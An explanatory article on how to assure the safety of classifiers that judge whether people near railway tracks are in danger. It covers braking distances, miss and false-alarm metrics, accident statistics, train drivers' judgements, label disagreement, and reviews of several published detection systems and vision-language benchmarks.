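# Safety assurance of classifiers that flag people in danger near railway tracks

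## What the classifier has to decide and why its errors are hard to assess

Railway companies and research institutes are developing software that uses images from cameras on the front of a train or beside the track to decide whether a person in view is in danger from a train. The software is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. It derives its sorting rule from a large set of labelled example images rather than following one written by an engineer. Safety assurance means showing, before anyone relies on such a system, that it is safe enough for its job. This is unusually difficult for this kind of classifier because nobody can read the rule to see where it will go wrong, and the failures that matter most are rare and usually fatal.

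One camera image shows a passenger waiting for a train on a platform, and another shows a child playing in the gravel beside an open stretch of line. Each contains one person, at about the same distance from the rails. Person detection means finding every person in an image without judging whether they are at risk, so a perfect person detector gives the same answer for both images. Danger classification means deciding whether a scene as a whole is dangerous, which depends on where people are and what they are doing. A perfect danger classifier flags only the image of the child.

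The psychologists Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, use the platform case to argue that research on obstacle detection concentrates too much on identifying objects. People are normally present near the tracks in many places, and those who are safe belong to the same object class as those about to be hit, so better identification alone cannot separate them. Train drivers tell them apart partly from what a person seems to be doing and intending.

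An obvious fix is to combine person detection with a map of the danger zone, the space in which a passing train would hit a person, and flag only the people inside it. The chief merit of this rule is that anyone can check a decision against it with a tape measure. It handles the passenger on the platform, but it does not flag the child, who is outside the danger zone until a ball rolls across the rails. Whether a flag at that moment is early enough depends on how fast the train can stop and on who or what has to stop it.

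### Who acts on the output

*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a Siemens keynote on a German research project for driverless regional trains, sets out the rail industry's four grades of automation. At grade 1, a driver operates the train by hand. At grade 2, the train runs itself between stops while a driver in the cab watches for obstructions. Grades 3 and 4 are driverless, with other staff on board at grade 3 and none at grade 4.

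The step from grade 2 to grade 3 removes the person who watches the track. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), a paper presenting a set of railway images, describes watching the danger zone as one of the driver's main tasks and the hardest to automate. Some metros, such as the Nuremberg U-Bahn, already run without drivers, but they need no person detection on the train because they run in tunnels and other enclosed spaces. An ordinary main line has level crossings and long unfenced stretches.

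A danger classifier can either advise a person or brake the train by itself, as driverless operation requires. When it advises, a driver gets a warning in the cab, or a controller in an operations centre gets an alert with a picture and decides what to do. An error matters more when the classifier controls the brakes, because no one can correct it before it affects the train. If the classifier only advises, a driver who has kept looking may still see a person it missed, and can disregard a warning about an empty track.

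### Why danger has to be judged early

Suppose a train travels at 120 km/h, which is 33.3 metres per second, and brakes at a steady 0.7 metres per second squared. That deceleration is an assumption for the sake of the example; real values vary with the train, the gradient and the state of the rails. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

33.3² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 790 metres

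The stop takes about 48 seconds, and each second of processing before the brakes engage adds another 33 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same train at 160 km/h needs about 1,400 metres to stop.

A late flag achieves little. If the classifier flags a person when the train is 400 metres away and the brakes go on at once, the train still passes the spot at about 85 km/h. It gets there in 14 seconds, compared with 12 without braking. The extra two seconds may help an alert adult who is already stepping clear, but they don't help someone lying unconscious on the rails.

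To stop short of the child, a train has to begin braking 24 seconds before it would have reached the child at full speed, but a child needs only a few seconds to get from the gravel onto the track. The purely geometric rule, which triggers braking only once someone enters the danger zone, will therefore often trigger it too late. Müller and Schmidt argue more generally that, with such braking distances, there is usually no time to let an ambiguous situation resolve itself, so whoever is watching has to infer what will happen. They also say that the other simple policy, braking for every person anywhere near the line, would make train operation completely inefficient.

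People also appear smaller in the image the farther away they are, which leaves less detail to classify. The camera that Tagiew and colleagues mounted on a locomotive produces images 1,920 pixels wide, with a horizontal field of view of 85.7 degrees. By simple lens geometry, an adult 1.7 metres tall would appear about 18 pixels high at 100 metres and about two pixels high at 790 metres. They chose that wide lens for recordings at a test centre, and a longer lens would enlarge the figure but narrow the view. Still, a system for fast lines has to judge posture and activity, which distinguish the child from the passenger, at distances where a person is barely visible in a standard wide-angle image.

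### Misses, false alarms and what each costs

A danger classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous scene that it fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag raised where there is no danger. For a person detector, a miss is a person it fails to find, and a false alarm is an object, such as a signal post, that it mistakes for a person. Assessors need to define the task before counting errors, because flagging a passenger who is waiting safely is correct for person detection but a false alarm for danger classification.

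The following counts are invented, for a test on 10,000 scenes of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenes | 95 | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless scenes | 380 (false alarms) | 9,520 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95 per cent. Precision is the share of the system's flags that are real cases, here 95 out of 475, or 20 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is often the first number a developer quotes. It is about 96 per cent here, but it is almost useless as a measure because a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent and miss every dangerous scene.

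Precision also depends on how common danger is in the test. If danger occurs in one scene in a thousand on the real line instead of one in a hundred, and the classifier behaves as before, recall stays at 95 per cent but precision drops to about 2.4 per cent, or roughly one correct flag in 41. Test sets usually contain far more danger than the line does, because developers need examples to test on, so precision tends to be higher in the laboratory than on the line.

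The measured error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per frame or per encounter, meaning one whole approach of a train to a person. A camera taking 25 frames a second records about 600 frames as a train travels 790 metres at 120 km/h. A classifier that misses the person in a few scattered frames may still flag the encounter in good time, but one that misses the person in every distant frame and detects them in every near one can have respectable recall per frame without ever flagging anyone early enough for the train to stop.

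If the classifier misses a person in danger, that person may be killed. The driver, where there is one, can also be harmed, and Müller and Schmidt cite research on the acute psychological disturbances that drivers suffer after hitting someone. A false alarm that stops a train delays it and, on a busy line, the trains behind it. Frequent false alarms can also cause misses when a person checks the alerts, though this effect is harder to quantify than a delay. Someone who has checked forty false alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may look at it late or carelessly, even if the classifier has correctly flagged a danger.

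Most classifiers compute a score for each image and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold that engineers set. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous scenes but raises more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both missed dangers and false alarms, and the right threshold depends on how often real danger occurs.

### How often people die on the tracks

According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), 750 people died in railway accidents in the European Union in 2024, the latest year with official figures. Of these, 492 were unauthorised persons, meaning people who had no permission to be on the tracks, and 191 were users of level crossings, including pedestrians and people in vehicles. Only 16 were train passengers. Eurostat counts suicides separately and gives 2,357 for the same year, more than three times the number of accident deaths.

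Accident deaths have fallen considerably from 1,245 in 2010. Progress has been less clear for railway staff. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Progress on safety and interoperability* (2026) reports nearly 30 worker deaths a year. Track workers are hard for a danger classifier to assess because their job keeps them close to the rails, where they are safe most of the time.

Deaths are rare relative to traffic. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024) gives a rate of about 0.21 deaths per million train-kilometres for 2022, excluding suicides, or roughly one death for every 5 million train-kilometres. At that rate, a train covering 200,000 kilometres a year would be involved in one death every 25 years on average. The annual totals are large only because there is so much traffic. IRG-Rail's *14th Annual Market Monitoring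 Working Document* (2026) records 4.63 billion train-kilometres in 2024 across 31 countries, a wider group than the EU. The agency also found at least a tenfold gap between the countries with the lowest and highest death rates, so the EU figure is a poor guide to any particular line.

Including suicides raises the death rate by a factor of about four. The agency counted 805 accident deaths and 2,399 suicides in 2022, which together come to roughly one death per 1.2 million train-kilometres. The choice of figure matters because the European rules for safety assessment consider only accidents. Tagiew and colleagues reasonably object that this distinction doesn't help anyone building a detector, because a camera shows a person on the track either way and suicidal intent can become known only after the event, if at all. Even then, suicides are hard to separate from accidents, so the agency groups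 suicides with trespasser deaths when it compares countries.

When a train does hit someone, the outcome is severe. In the accidents that Eurostat classes as accidents to persons by rolling stock in motion, about 536 people died in 2024 and 301 suffered serious injuries. (Those figures leave out people who escaped with minor injuries, so they overstate the risk of death somewhat.)

None of these numbers counts encounters between trains and people. Tables of deaths leave out the trespasser who hears the train and walks off the track, and the child who stays on the gravel. The figures also do not show how many people a good classifier could have saved, since a fast train cannot stop for someone who steps out fifty metres ahead. They do show that an operator cannot put a classifier into service and rely on the accident record to find out whether it works, because the evidence would take years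 to accumulate and would consist of deaths.

### What an assessor has to be shown

The judgement therefore has to come first, and it is made by an assessor, the independent expert or body that decides whether the evidence for a system's safety is sufficient. The developer presents that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Both sides know roughly what such an argument looks like for conventional railway equipment, but not yet for classifiers. According to Zeller, as of 2025 there was no safety standard for AI-based perception on railways, there were no established tools and processes, and the requirements for the assessment itself were unclear. On one slide, Zeller sets machine learning metrics beside the requirements of a safety function and questions whether the metrics are really evidence, and for what.

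In the invented test above, the classifier missed five of 100 dangerous scenes. The five misses may have nothing in common, or the test may have contained exactly five people lying down, all of whom the classifier missed. Recall is 95 per cent in both cases, but in the second the classifier would miss anyone who has collapsed on the track. That would be an error mode, a recurring way of failing that an engineer can name and reproduce. An assessor needs to know about the error mode, not just the recall figure, to demand new training images or a second sensor, or to refuse approval.

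Image classifiers' errors are hard to predict because they need not resemble human mistakes. Müller and Schmidt collect well-known examples from outside the railway. Classifiers have failed to recognise a cow because it stood on a beach, and have mistaken a cat for an elephant because the cat's skin was wrinkled. The classifier that missed the cow had presumably learned to rely on the background, which works very well when cows are in fields. A railway classifier could similarly rely on orange safety jackets and do well on every test image of track workers. For this reason, Zeller's project aims to show in its safety case that the system gives the right results for the right reasons, as far as anyone can establish them.

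Assurance of a danger classifier therefore has to meet two demands. Its error modes must be understandable to an assessor, who is usually not the person who built it and may know railways far better than neural networks. Tests must also provide enough evidence to bound the rate of rare fatal misses, which takes a large number of encounters. Even a hundred dangerous scenes without a miss would leave room for a miss rate of nearly 3 per cent. Neither demand is sufficient alone. An assessor may understand why a system misses people lying down without knowing how often that will happen on a given line. A bound on the miss rate holds only for encounters like those in the test, and the assessor needs to know what the classifier responds to in order to judge whether encounters on the line will be similar.

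## How train drivers judge whether a person is in danger

To count a classifier's misses, a tester has to know which scenes were dangerous. No instrument can measure whether a child on the gravel is in danger, so a person has to judge it. Train drivers are the obvious people to ask because they make this judgement every day at work. Müller and Schmidt interviewed 33 drivers in Germany to find out how they do it.

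All 33 drivers were men, with between one and 45 years in the job and an average of almost 20. Each looked at 15 still images of the view from a train and answered five questions about each one: how dangerous the situation was on a scale from 1 to 10, why, what would make it less dangerous, what would make it more dangerous, and how ambiguous it was. Müller and Schmidt chose stills over video because drivers watching a video take in movement without thinking about it and may never mention it. With a still, drivers have to say that they would need to know which way the person is walking.

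| Image | Average danger rating |
|---|---|
| Several people on a suburban platform, all behind the safety line | 1.9 |
| One person in a hood at the end of a platform, staring towards the tracks | 2.2 |
| Tree leaning towards the tracks | 3.7 |
| Flat pile of cardboard boxes on a switch | 3.8 |
| Track worker walking between two tracks | 4.4 |
| Person about to enter a pedestrian crossing in a station, cyclist approaching | 4.5 |
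| Group behind trees, one person leaving the tracks, another facing away with a camera | 4.9 |
| Construction site with three workers, two of them next to the tracks without a fence | 5.1 |
| Unsecured level crossing with one car on the tracks and another approaching | 6.0 |
| Five sheep next to the tracks | 6.7 |
| Elderly person on crutches leaving the tracks, small yellow object on the rail | 6.8 |
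| Child and parent walking next to the tracks in rain, child in a hood and facing away | 7.6 |
| Person walking between the rails towards the train | 7.9 |
| Pram on the tracks, nobody in sight | 8.0 |
| Fallen birch on the tracks | 8.1 |

These ratings are only a rough guide. A still image does not show how fast the train is going, and Müller and Schmidt point out that any image could get any rating from 1 to 10 depending on the speed a driver assumed, so they did not analyse the numbers. They consider the ambiguity ratings uninterpretable, because some drivers rated whether they knew what was happening and others rated whether they knew how to react.

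Even so, the ratings do not follow distance from the rails. The child beside the track scores almost as high as the person between the rails, and far higher than the worker walking between two tracks. The image with the most people has the lowest rating.

### What drivers look for and what they infer

The drivers' explanations were the main data. Müller and Schmidt transcribed the interviews and marked every statement relevant to risk, including hypothetical ones such as "it could be darker". This produced 11,741 statements, or about 24 per driver per image. They then merged statements with the same content into concepts, between 237 and 574 per image, and sorted the concepts into categories they derived from the answers.

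Of the statements, 39.8 per cent are about people and 18.5 per cent are about objects and animals. Most of the rest are about the surroundings: how the train is running, especially its speed (13.6 per cent); the infrastructure (9.9 per cent); light and weather (7.4 per cent); and safety measures such as barriers (7.2 per cent). The statements about people break down as follows.

| What drivers mentioned about people | Share of all statements | Example |
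|---|---|---|
| Identity | 9.6% | a child, a track worker |
| Mental states | 7.1% | cannot hear the train |
| Position | 6.9% | behind the safety line |
| Movement | 5.9% | walking towards the tracks |
| Action | 5.2% | waiting for a train |
| Physical features | 4.9% | wearing a hood, back to the train |

So drivers talked about people's mental states slightly more often than about their positions. These shares depend on the choice of images, and how often drivers mentioned a factor does not necessarily show how important it is. For example, most drivers did not repeat for every picture that speed matters. The recruitment notice from TU Dresden may also have encouraged drivers to stress the subtler parts of the job, because it told them that the study would help to show why AI could not simply take their place.

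Drivers infer different things about track workers than about ordinary people. With track workers, they thought about knowledge, such as whether the person knew how the switches were set, and hardly at all about intentions or emotions. They took a raised hand to mean that the worker had seen the train and would stay clear. With ordinary people, they thought about intentions and emotions and hardly at all about knowledge. They most often mentioned whether someone could see or hear the train when looking at the images of the child in the rain and the person between the rails. The image of the abandoned pram drew the most remarks about intentions, because several drivers expected a mother to come running back for it.

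Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, surveyed 68 train drivers in Serbia and describe how drivers' responses depend on who is on the track. For a worker, even a close one, drivers only sound a warning, because they assume the worker is trained and fit enough to step aside in time. For a small child, they start braking from far away.

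The same cue can also mean different things depending on the situation. Müller and Schmidt's drivers thought that a person wearing a hood in the rain might not notice the train, but they suspected suicidal intentions if the person wore a hood in bright sunshine. A lone person on a platform is normal if a passenger train is due but worrying if none is. Drivers know the timetable and local facts, such as that people cross the line in summer to reach a lake, but a camera image doesn't contain this information.

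### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

Müller and Schmidt organise all this with a standard psychological model of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Its three levels are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen. In the image of the child, a driver perceives a small figure in a hood, facing away, in the rain, close to the rails. The driver understands that the child has probably not noticed the train, and anticipates that the child may step onto the track. Person detection covers part of the first level, whereas danger classification needs all three.

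The two cars at the level crossing show that judging danger by position alone can be badly wrong. Several of the German drivers were not worried about the car on the tracks, which would be gone by the time they arrived, but they were worried about the one still approaching. Rosić and colleagues give the same example. To use invented numbers, suppose a train at 120 km/h is at the last point from which it can still stop, 24 seconds from the crossing. The first car is moving at 10 km/h and has 8 metres to go, so it will be clear in three seconds. The second is 330 metres from the crossing at 50 km/h and will reach it at the same time as the train. A rule based only on the danger zone would flag the first car but not the second.

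The second car may stop. At 50 km/h it needs roughly 30 metres to do so, and the motorist can therefore wait more than 20 seconds before braking. By then the train can no longer stop short of the crossing, so the train driver has to guess before that point whether the motorist has noticed the train.

### How far the experts disagree

Müller and Schmidt published only the average ratings, so their study does not show how widely drivers differed on any one image. Indirect signs suggest they differed quite a lot. The number of statements per image ranged from 3 to 68 and had no relation to years of experience. Some drivers concentrated on people's actions, others on their mental states. They sometimes drew different conclusions from the same cue. Several took the small yellow object on the rail for a brake shoe that could derail the train, while one thought it was a detonator (a small explosive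 charge that warns drivers) placed there because of a defective train ahead.

Bescop, Goeman and colleagues (2024), in *SMART-RD*, measured disagreement directly, though with three annotators rather than a group of drivers. The annotators labelled 8,500 images taken from trains and trams, rating the general risk as secure, moderate or high and scoring separate aspects, including the risk from people and other users of the space, from 0 to 10. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

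alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers draw conclusions only when alpha is at least 0.667. Alpha was 0.78 for the risk from people and other users, but only 0.59 for general risk, even though the annotators had discussed their criteria over a first batch of images. They disagreed, for example, about a pedestrian waiting on a platform. One annotator saw no serious danger, while the others tended to rate the danger as high once the train was within a certain distance.

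Judging danger is difficult partly because people mean different things by it. In *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) asked eight people in the British rail industry to define railway safety. Drivers described it as getting from A to B without hitting anyone, while route designers described it as everyone following the rules. A trespasser walking away from the track might be safe by the first definition but not the second.

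The "correct" label is therefore uncertain, which limits what a test can show about a classifier's safety. Suppose one driver marks 100 scenes in a test set as dangerous, and a second driver marks 90 of the same scenes and ten others. A classifier that reproduces the first driver's judgement perfectly has a recall of 100 per cent by that driver's labels and 90 per cent by the second's. The test cannot show whether the ten misses are failures of the classifier or a difference of opinion between the drivers. A claimed miss rate of 1 or 2 per cent means little when it is measured against such labels.

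Bescop and colleagues saw an effect of this kind with a real model. They trained and tested the same type of image classifier three times on risk from people and other users, changing only how they combined the three annotators' scores. Accuracy was 66 per cent when they used the lowest score for each image, 80 per cent with the highest and 81 per cent with the median. Guessing would have achieved 50 per cent, because half the test images were risky and half were harmless. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because changing the labels also changes what the model learns and which images end up in the balanced test. But fifteen percentage points is a large effect for a choice that a developer might mention only briefly.

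### Ways of handling uncertain labels

Average ratings are more reliable with more labellers. In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues, 2023), 1,378 people rated photographs taken from a car, with about 650 ratings per image. The average ratings from two halves of the group correlated at 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Individual raters' scores correlated with the average at only 0.41, so one labeller's rating is a poor estimate of the group's.

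A steady average can still be wrong. In the study's statistical model, images taken at higher speed got lower risk ratings, presumably because fast roads look orderly. Ratings also varied by country, with Ukrainian raters averaging 24 out of 100 and Americans 38. The two groups would therefore rate quite different numbers of scenes above any fixed threshold for "dangerous", even if they ranked the scenes in much the same order.

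Agreement statistics help an assessor judge how far to trust the labels, but a single overall figure can hide where the disagreement lies, which may be mainly in scenes with someone at the platform edge. Dropping the disputed images makes the test easier than real operation, where borderline cases will still occur. When Bescop and colleagues left out images with low but non-zero scores for the risk from the surroundings, accuracy on that label rose from 77 to 89 per cent. They did keep images with strong disagreement in the data set they published.

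Psychologists can also do without a correct label. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) scored each decision of a simulated AI by whether the participant agreed with it, on the grounds that some people might not see danger even in a person walking on the tracks if they assumed that the person had seen the train. This suits a study of opinions, but it would give a safety assessor a separate accuracy figure for each judge.

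Labelling physical facts instead of danger removes much of the disagreement. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) described images of trespassers by whether the person was more or less than one metre from the tracks, which way they were facing and whether they were walking. Two labellers with a decent view should nearly always agree on these facts. Somebody still has to write the rule that turns "walking, within a metre, facing away" into "dangerous", and the experts may disagree about that too. But they can debate the rule openly and once, instead of deciding it implicitly in thousands of separate labels. This approach loses any detail that nobody thought to put on the list of facts, such as the hood in bright sunshine.

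A developer could also label video scenes by what happened next. This is objective, but it counts a child who stayed on the gravel as safe, even though a driver would have been right to worry. The drivers in Rosić and colleagues' survey recalled 255 near misses with people and 53 collisions. If only collisions were labelled as dangerous, all those near misses would be labelled harmless, including the ones where the driver prevented a collision by braking.

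### The case for a fixed geometric rule

An engineer can reasonably conclude from this that a railway should not try to automate the driver's judgement at all. A narrow detector with a fixed rule might instead flag any person within two metres of the rails, in daylight, at a range of up to 800 metres. An assessor can test that rule with dummies at measured positions, and every trial has one right answer. Researchers who study human behaviour also use fixed rules when they need something to count. Schneider, Krueger and colleagues (2021), for instance, defined risk-taking on crowded platforms as stepping into the strip next to the tracks.

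Nobody can test inferred intention in this way, because if an actor is asked to look distracted or desperate, the test measures how the classifier responds to acting. Developers also cannot easily write the drivers' reasoning down as a specification. Müller and Schmidt tried simple rules on their interviews and found counterexamples to each, and when they added exceptions, the combinations soon became absurd. They also doubt that a system could learn the reasoning from images, since drivers draw on everyday experience. That doubt is weaker now that general-purpose models learn from enormous amounts of text as well as pictures, but a model that has learned to make such inferences is no easier to specify.

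The fixed rule also fails predictably. An assessor knows in advance that it will not flag the child on the gravel, and can demand a fence or a lower speed limit where children play. Widening the zone is less attractive because it would take in waiting passengers and track workers. Rosić and colleagues add that the railway's traditional principle of treating every doubtful case as the worst case has limits here, since emergency braking can itself derail a train, and a train without staff takes far longer to restart. They define an obstacle as anything in the space the train needs, or anything nearby that could realistically get there. Deciding what could "realistically" get there requires the same judgement that the fixed rule was supposed to avoid.

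The rule is therefore most convincing on lines where hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to be near the track, or where trains are slow enough to stop after a person steps onto it. Elsewhere, a developer could keep the rule and add a learned judgement of people's intentions that can only raise extra flags, so that a wrong guess could cause a false alarm but could not cancel a flag raised by the rule. The system would still brake every time for a track worker who has seen the train and is about to step aside.

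## Three published classifiers and the images behind them

Researchers have built systems of both kinds, and at least one that fits neither. SMART-RD, the 2024 project whose annotators disagreed about a pedestrian on a platform, relies on learned judgement alone. Bescop and colleagues trained its network to reproduce human risk scores. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) uses networks only to find the rails and the objects near them, then applies a written distance rule to make the decision. *CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts questions to vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and produce text.

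| | SMART-RD | RailSafeNet | CogRail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One image from a train or tram | One image from a tram cab | One image with an object already marked, plus a question |
| Output | Risky or not risky | A colour for each object, from green to red | One of three answers, such as "safe" or "serious threat" |
| What counts as danger | Three annotators' scores | An object within 60, 100 or 200 cm of the rails | An expert's label for each object |

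Only SMART-RD classifies whole scenes. The other two rate one object at a time, so a railway would have to add a step to classify the scene, such as treating it as dangerous if any object in it is rated dangerous.

### A learned risk label

Bescop and colleagues used RailSem19, a public set of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and fed it to a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The transformer was already trained to recognise everyday objects in a large photo collection, so they retrained only its last layer, separately for each of five labels: general risk, weather, light, other users of the space, and surroundings. The transformer reached 78 per cent accuracy on general risk and 81 per cent on risk from other users, compared with 66 and 69 per cent for a simpler network.

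Shrinking the images removes most of the detail about distant people. An adult about 100 metres away, seen through the wide lens described earlier, is 18 pixels high in a full-HD image but less than four pixels high after shrinking. The network can still distinguish a town from a forest, and that alone may help its score. The annotators rated very few rural scenes as risky, and their general risk scores correlated about as strongly with the surroundings (0.61) as with the people and vehicles in view (0.60).

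The annotators had scored every label except general risk from 0 to 10, so Bescop and colleagues had to decide which scores counted as risky. They tried four ways of dividing the scale. The table gives the accuracy for each.

| Not risky | Risky | Left out | Weather | Light | Other users | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–10 | – | 71% | 87% | 82% | 77% |
| 0 | 6–10 | 1–5 | 86% | 94% | 81% | 89% |
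| 0–2 | 3–10 | – | 80% | 86% | 67% | 80% |
| 0–5 | 6–10 | – | 77% | 93% | 78% | 77% |

Leaving out scores from 1 to 5 makes the task easier because the two remaining classes look less alike. Their labels are also more reliable, since the annotators' scores varied most at the low end. Bescop and colleagues therefore prefer this division. But accuracy did not improve for the label that matters most here, the risk from other users. It was 82 per cent with the low scores and 81 per cent without them.

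A score of 0 for other users presumably often means that nobody is in view. If so, a network can do well on the first division by detecting whether anyone is there, without detecting whether they are in danger. Accuracy drops to 67 per cent when the boundary moves up to between 2 and 3, which would fit that explanation, though the 78 per cent for the highest boundary fits it less well. Accuracy also varied by several points between repetitions of the same test, so small differences in the table mean little.

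An assessor can learn little about misses from the accuracy scores. Half of the test images were risky and half were not, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless images that the network leaves unflagged. An accuracy of 81 per cent is compatible with any recall from about 63 to 100 per cent. If recall and the unflagged share were both 81 per cent, the network would miss about one in five risky images and falsely flag about one in five harmless ones.

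When the network misclassifies an image, an assessor has no intermediate result to inspect. The cause could be a questionable score from an annotator, the way the three scores were combined, the boundary between the classes, or something the network learned. The assessor can look for a pattern among the errors, such as people in dark clothing, but would need many errors to find one.

### A distance rule fed by learned parts

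RailSafeNet produces its answer in three steps. One network, SegFormer, assigns each pixel to a class such as rail track or tram track. Another, YOLOv8, draws a box around each person, vehicle or other object. A written rule then works out how close each box is to the rails, using the fact that standard-gauge rails are always 1,435 millimetres apart:

pixels per millimetre = distance between the rails in pixels ÷ 1,435

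width of a zone in pixels = pixels per millimetre × width of the zone in millimetres

Where the rails are 100 pixels apart in a row of the image, the three zones, which extend 60, 100 and 200 centimetres from the rails, are about 42, 70 and 139 pixels wide on each side. Farther up the image, where the track is more distant and the rails are only 10 pixels apart, the zones are about 4, 7 and 14 pixels wide. The program repeats the calculation at different heights in the image and joins the edges, so it needs no depth sensor or information about the camera.

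It then checks twelve points around the edge of each box. If any point lies on the track or in the innermost zone, the object is labelled red. Objects in the next two zones are labelled orange and yellow, and everything farther away is green. Someone waiting 80 centimetres from the rails at a tram stop is therefore labelled orange, and a child playing three metres away is labelled green. The rule does not account for the direction in which either person is moving.

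The advantage of a written rule is that an assessor can find its faults on paper. Suppose a ten-metre lorry has stopped across the track, centred between the rails. If the twelve points are evenly spaced around the box, with four on each side including the corners, those along the bottom are 3.3 metres apart. The red zone, including the track, is only 2.6 metres wide, so it fits between two points and the lorry is classified as orange instead of red. An engineer can fix this by checking the whole bottom edge. The rule can also fail on a bend, where the track ahead can pass behind a person's head in the image. The upper points of the box then fall in a zone even though the person is standing well clear.

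The rule also becomes less accurate with distance. Where the rails are 10 pixels apart, a one-pixel error changes the width of every zone by a tenth, or 20 centimetres for the widest. Through the wide lens described earlier, the rails would be about 15 pixels apart at 100 metres and two pixels apart at 790 metres, the stopping distance of the train at 120 km/h. The rule may be accurate enough for a city tram, which Valach and Gruber designed the system for, but not for a fast train.

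Valach and Gruber tested the parts separately. For the rails and other pixel classes, they report an intersection over union of 65 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for an earlier network. This measure divides the area where the prediction and the label overlap by the total area they cover. Most of the improvement appeared only after they dropped ten of the 21 classes for poor labelling.

The detector's average precision for people was 81 per cent, up from 72 per cent before training on railway images. Its average across people, cars and trucks was 76 per cent. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, so it does not show how many people the detector would miss at the threshold an operator uses. The whole data set had only 234 labelled people. Valach and Gruber put a tenth of the images in the test set. If those images contained a tenth of the labelled people,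 one missed person would change recall by about four percentage points.

To test the distances, the researchers marked the three zones with tape around a stationary tram in a depot in Pilsen and photographed them from the driver's position. The calculated zones were off by at most three to four centimetres on a curved track. This is impressive, but it tests the geometry at close range, and the researchers had masked the other tracks in the images beforehand. They did not measure how often the complete system gives a person the right colour. As an example with invented numbers, if the detector finds 90 per cent of people and the system locates the rails correctly for 95 per cent of those, it rates only about 86 per cent of people correctly, even with a perfect rule.

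Errors are much easier to locate here than in SMART-RD, because an assessor can display the result of each step. If there is no box around the person, the detector failed. If there is a box but the rails are in the wrong place, SegFormer failed. If both are correct, the fault is in the rule. However, these results do not explain why the detector missed someone lying down, because the detector is a neural network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

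### Questions for a vision-language model

CogRail is a set of test questions about an object's position, movement and threat level, with three possible answers each. The object can be on the track, on the ballast (the gravel bed) or outside the railway. It can be stationary, moving harmlessly or moving in a way that could bring it onto the track. Its threat level can be safe, potential threat or serious threat. A person lingering on the ballast is a potential threat, and an obstacle on the track is a serious one.

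The image already has a box around the object, so the model does not have to find it. A second version of the test also outlines the track and the ballast. The questions therefore test the model's judgement after perfect person detection, and cannot show whether a real detector would have missed the person.

Tian and colleagues used 842 images. Of these, 347 come from MRSI, a public set of railway images, and 495 are RailSem19 scenes into which they pasted people, animals and vehicles from other photographs. They tested five open models with 6 to 11 billion parameters, which are small and dated by the standards of late 2026. Without railway training, the best of them, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

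Training on examples of all three questions together usually helped. On the threat question, the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose to 60 per cent on the MRSI images and 76 per cent on the RailSem19 images. The following results are for the MRSI images with the track and ballast outlined.

| Model | Recall for serious threats, untrained | Recall for serious threats, trained | Precision for serious threats, trained | Recall for potential threats, trained |
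|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12% | 84% | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 74% | 52% | 27% |
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision | 0% | 95% | 56% | 40% |
| Yi-VL | 0% | 84% | 29% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 20% | 79% | 39% | 27% |

The trained models correctly classified most of the serious threats but few of the potential ones, which include the child on the gravel. Some of those errors may be harmless, since a model that classifies a potential threat as serious would still flag it. The published results do not show how many potential threats the models classified as safe.

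These percentages are based on very small counts. The trained models' results are consistent with a test containing 19 serious threats and 15 potential ones, so LLaMA's 95 per cent means it missed one of the 19 serious threats. The untrained models' results are consistent with a different test containing 25 serious threats, so the columns do not show results on the same questions. For the RailSem19 images, the tables of threat results use the column headings from the movement question, so they give no usable recall for serious threats.

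A more basic problem with the movement question is that a still image does not show movement. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that judging movement and threat from a single image is inherently ambiguous, as the train drivers also found. The question is even stranger for the pasted figures, who were never near a railway.

In *RailVQA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added video and tested newer models. They wrote 1,168 questions about 584 short clips and another 20,000 about still images. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters and no railway training, correctly answered 84 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the clips. However, another Qwen model had written the reference answers, and people checked all the answers for the clips but only a sample for the stills. A third Qwen model graded the written explanations, so Qwen3-VL's high marks for them may partly reflect similarities among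 the three models.

### Whether a model's reasons explain its errors

A vision-language model can give a reason for its answer, which seems to be what an assessor needs. In CogRail, Tian and colleagues prompted models for reasons but scored only the chosen answer. RailVQA requires a scene description, a chain of reasoning and a plan before the final answer.

The reasons a model writes come from the same network as its answer, and they may not describe what produced that answer. A model might write that a worker is safe because he is facing the train, when the answer actually depended on his orange jacket. An assessor can test this by changing the picture so that the worker has his back to the train. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

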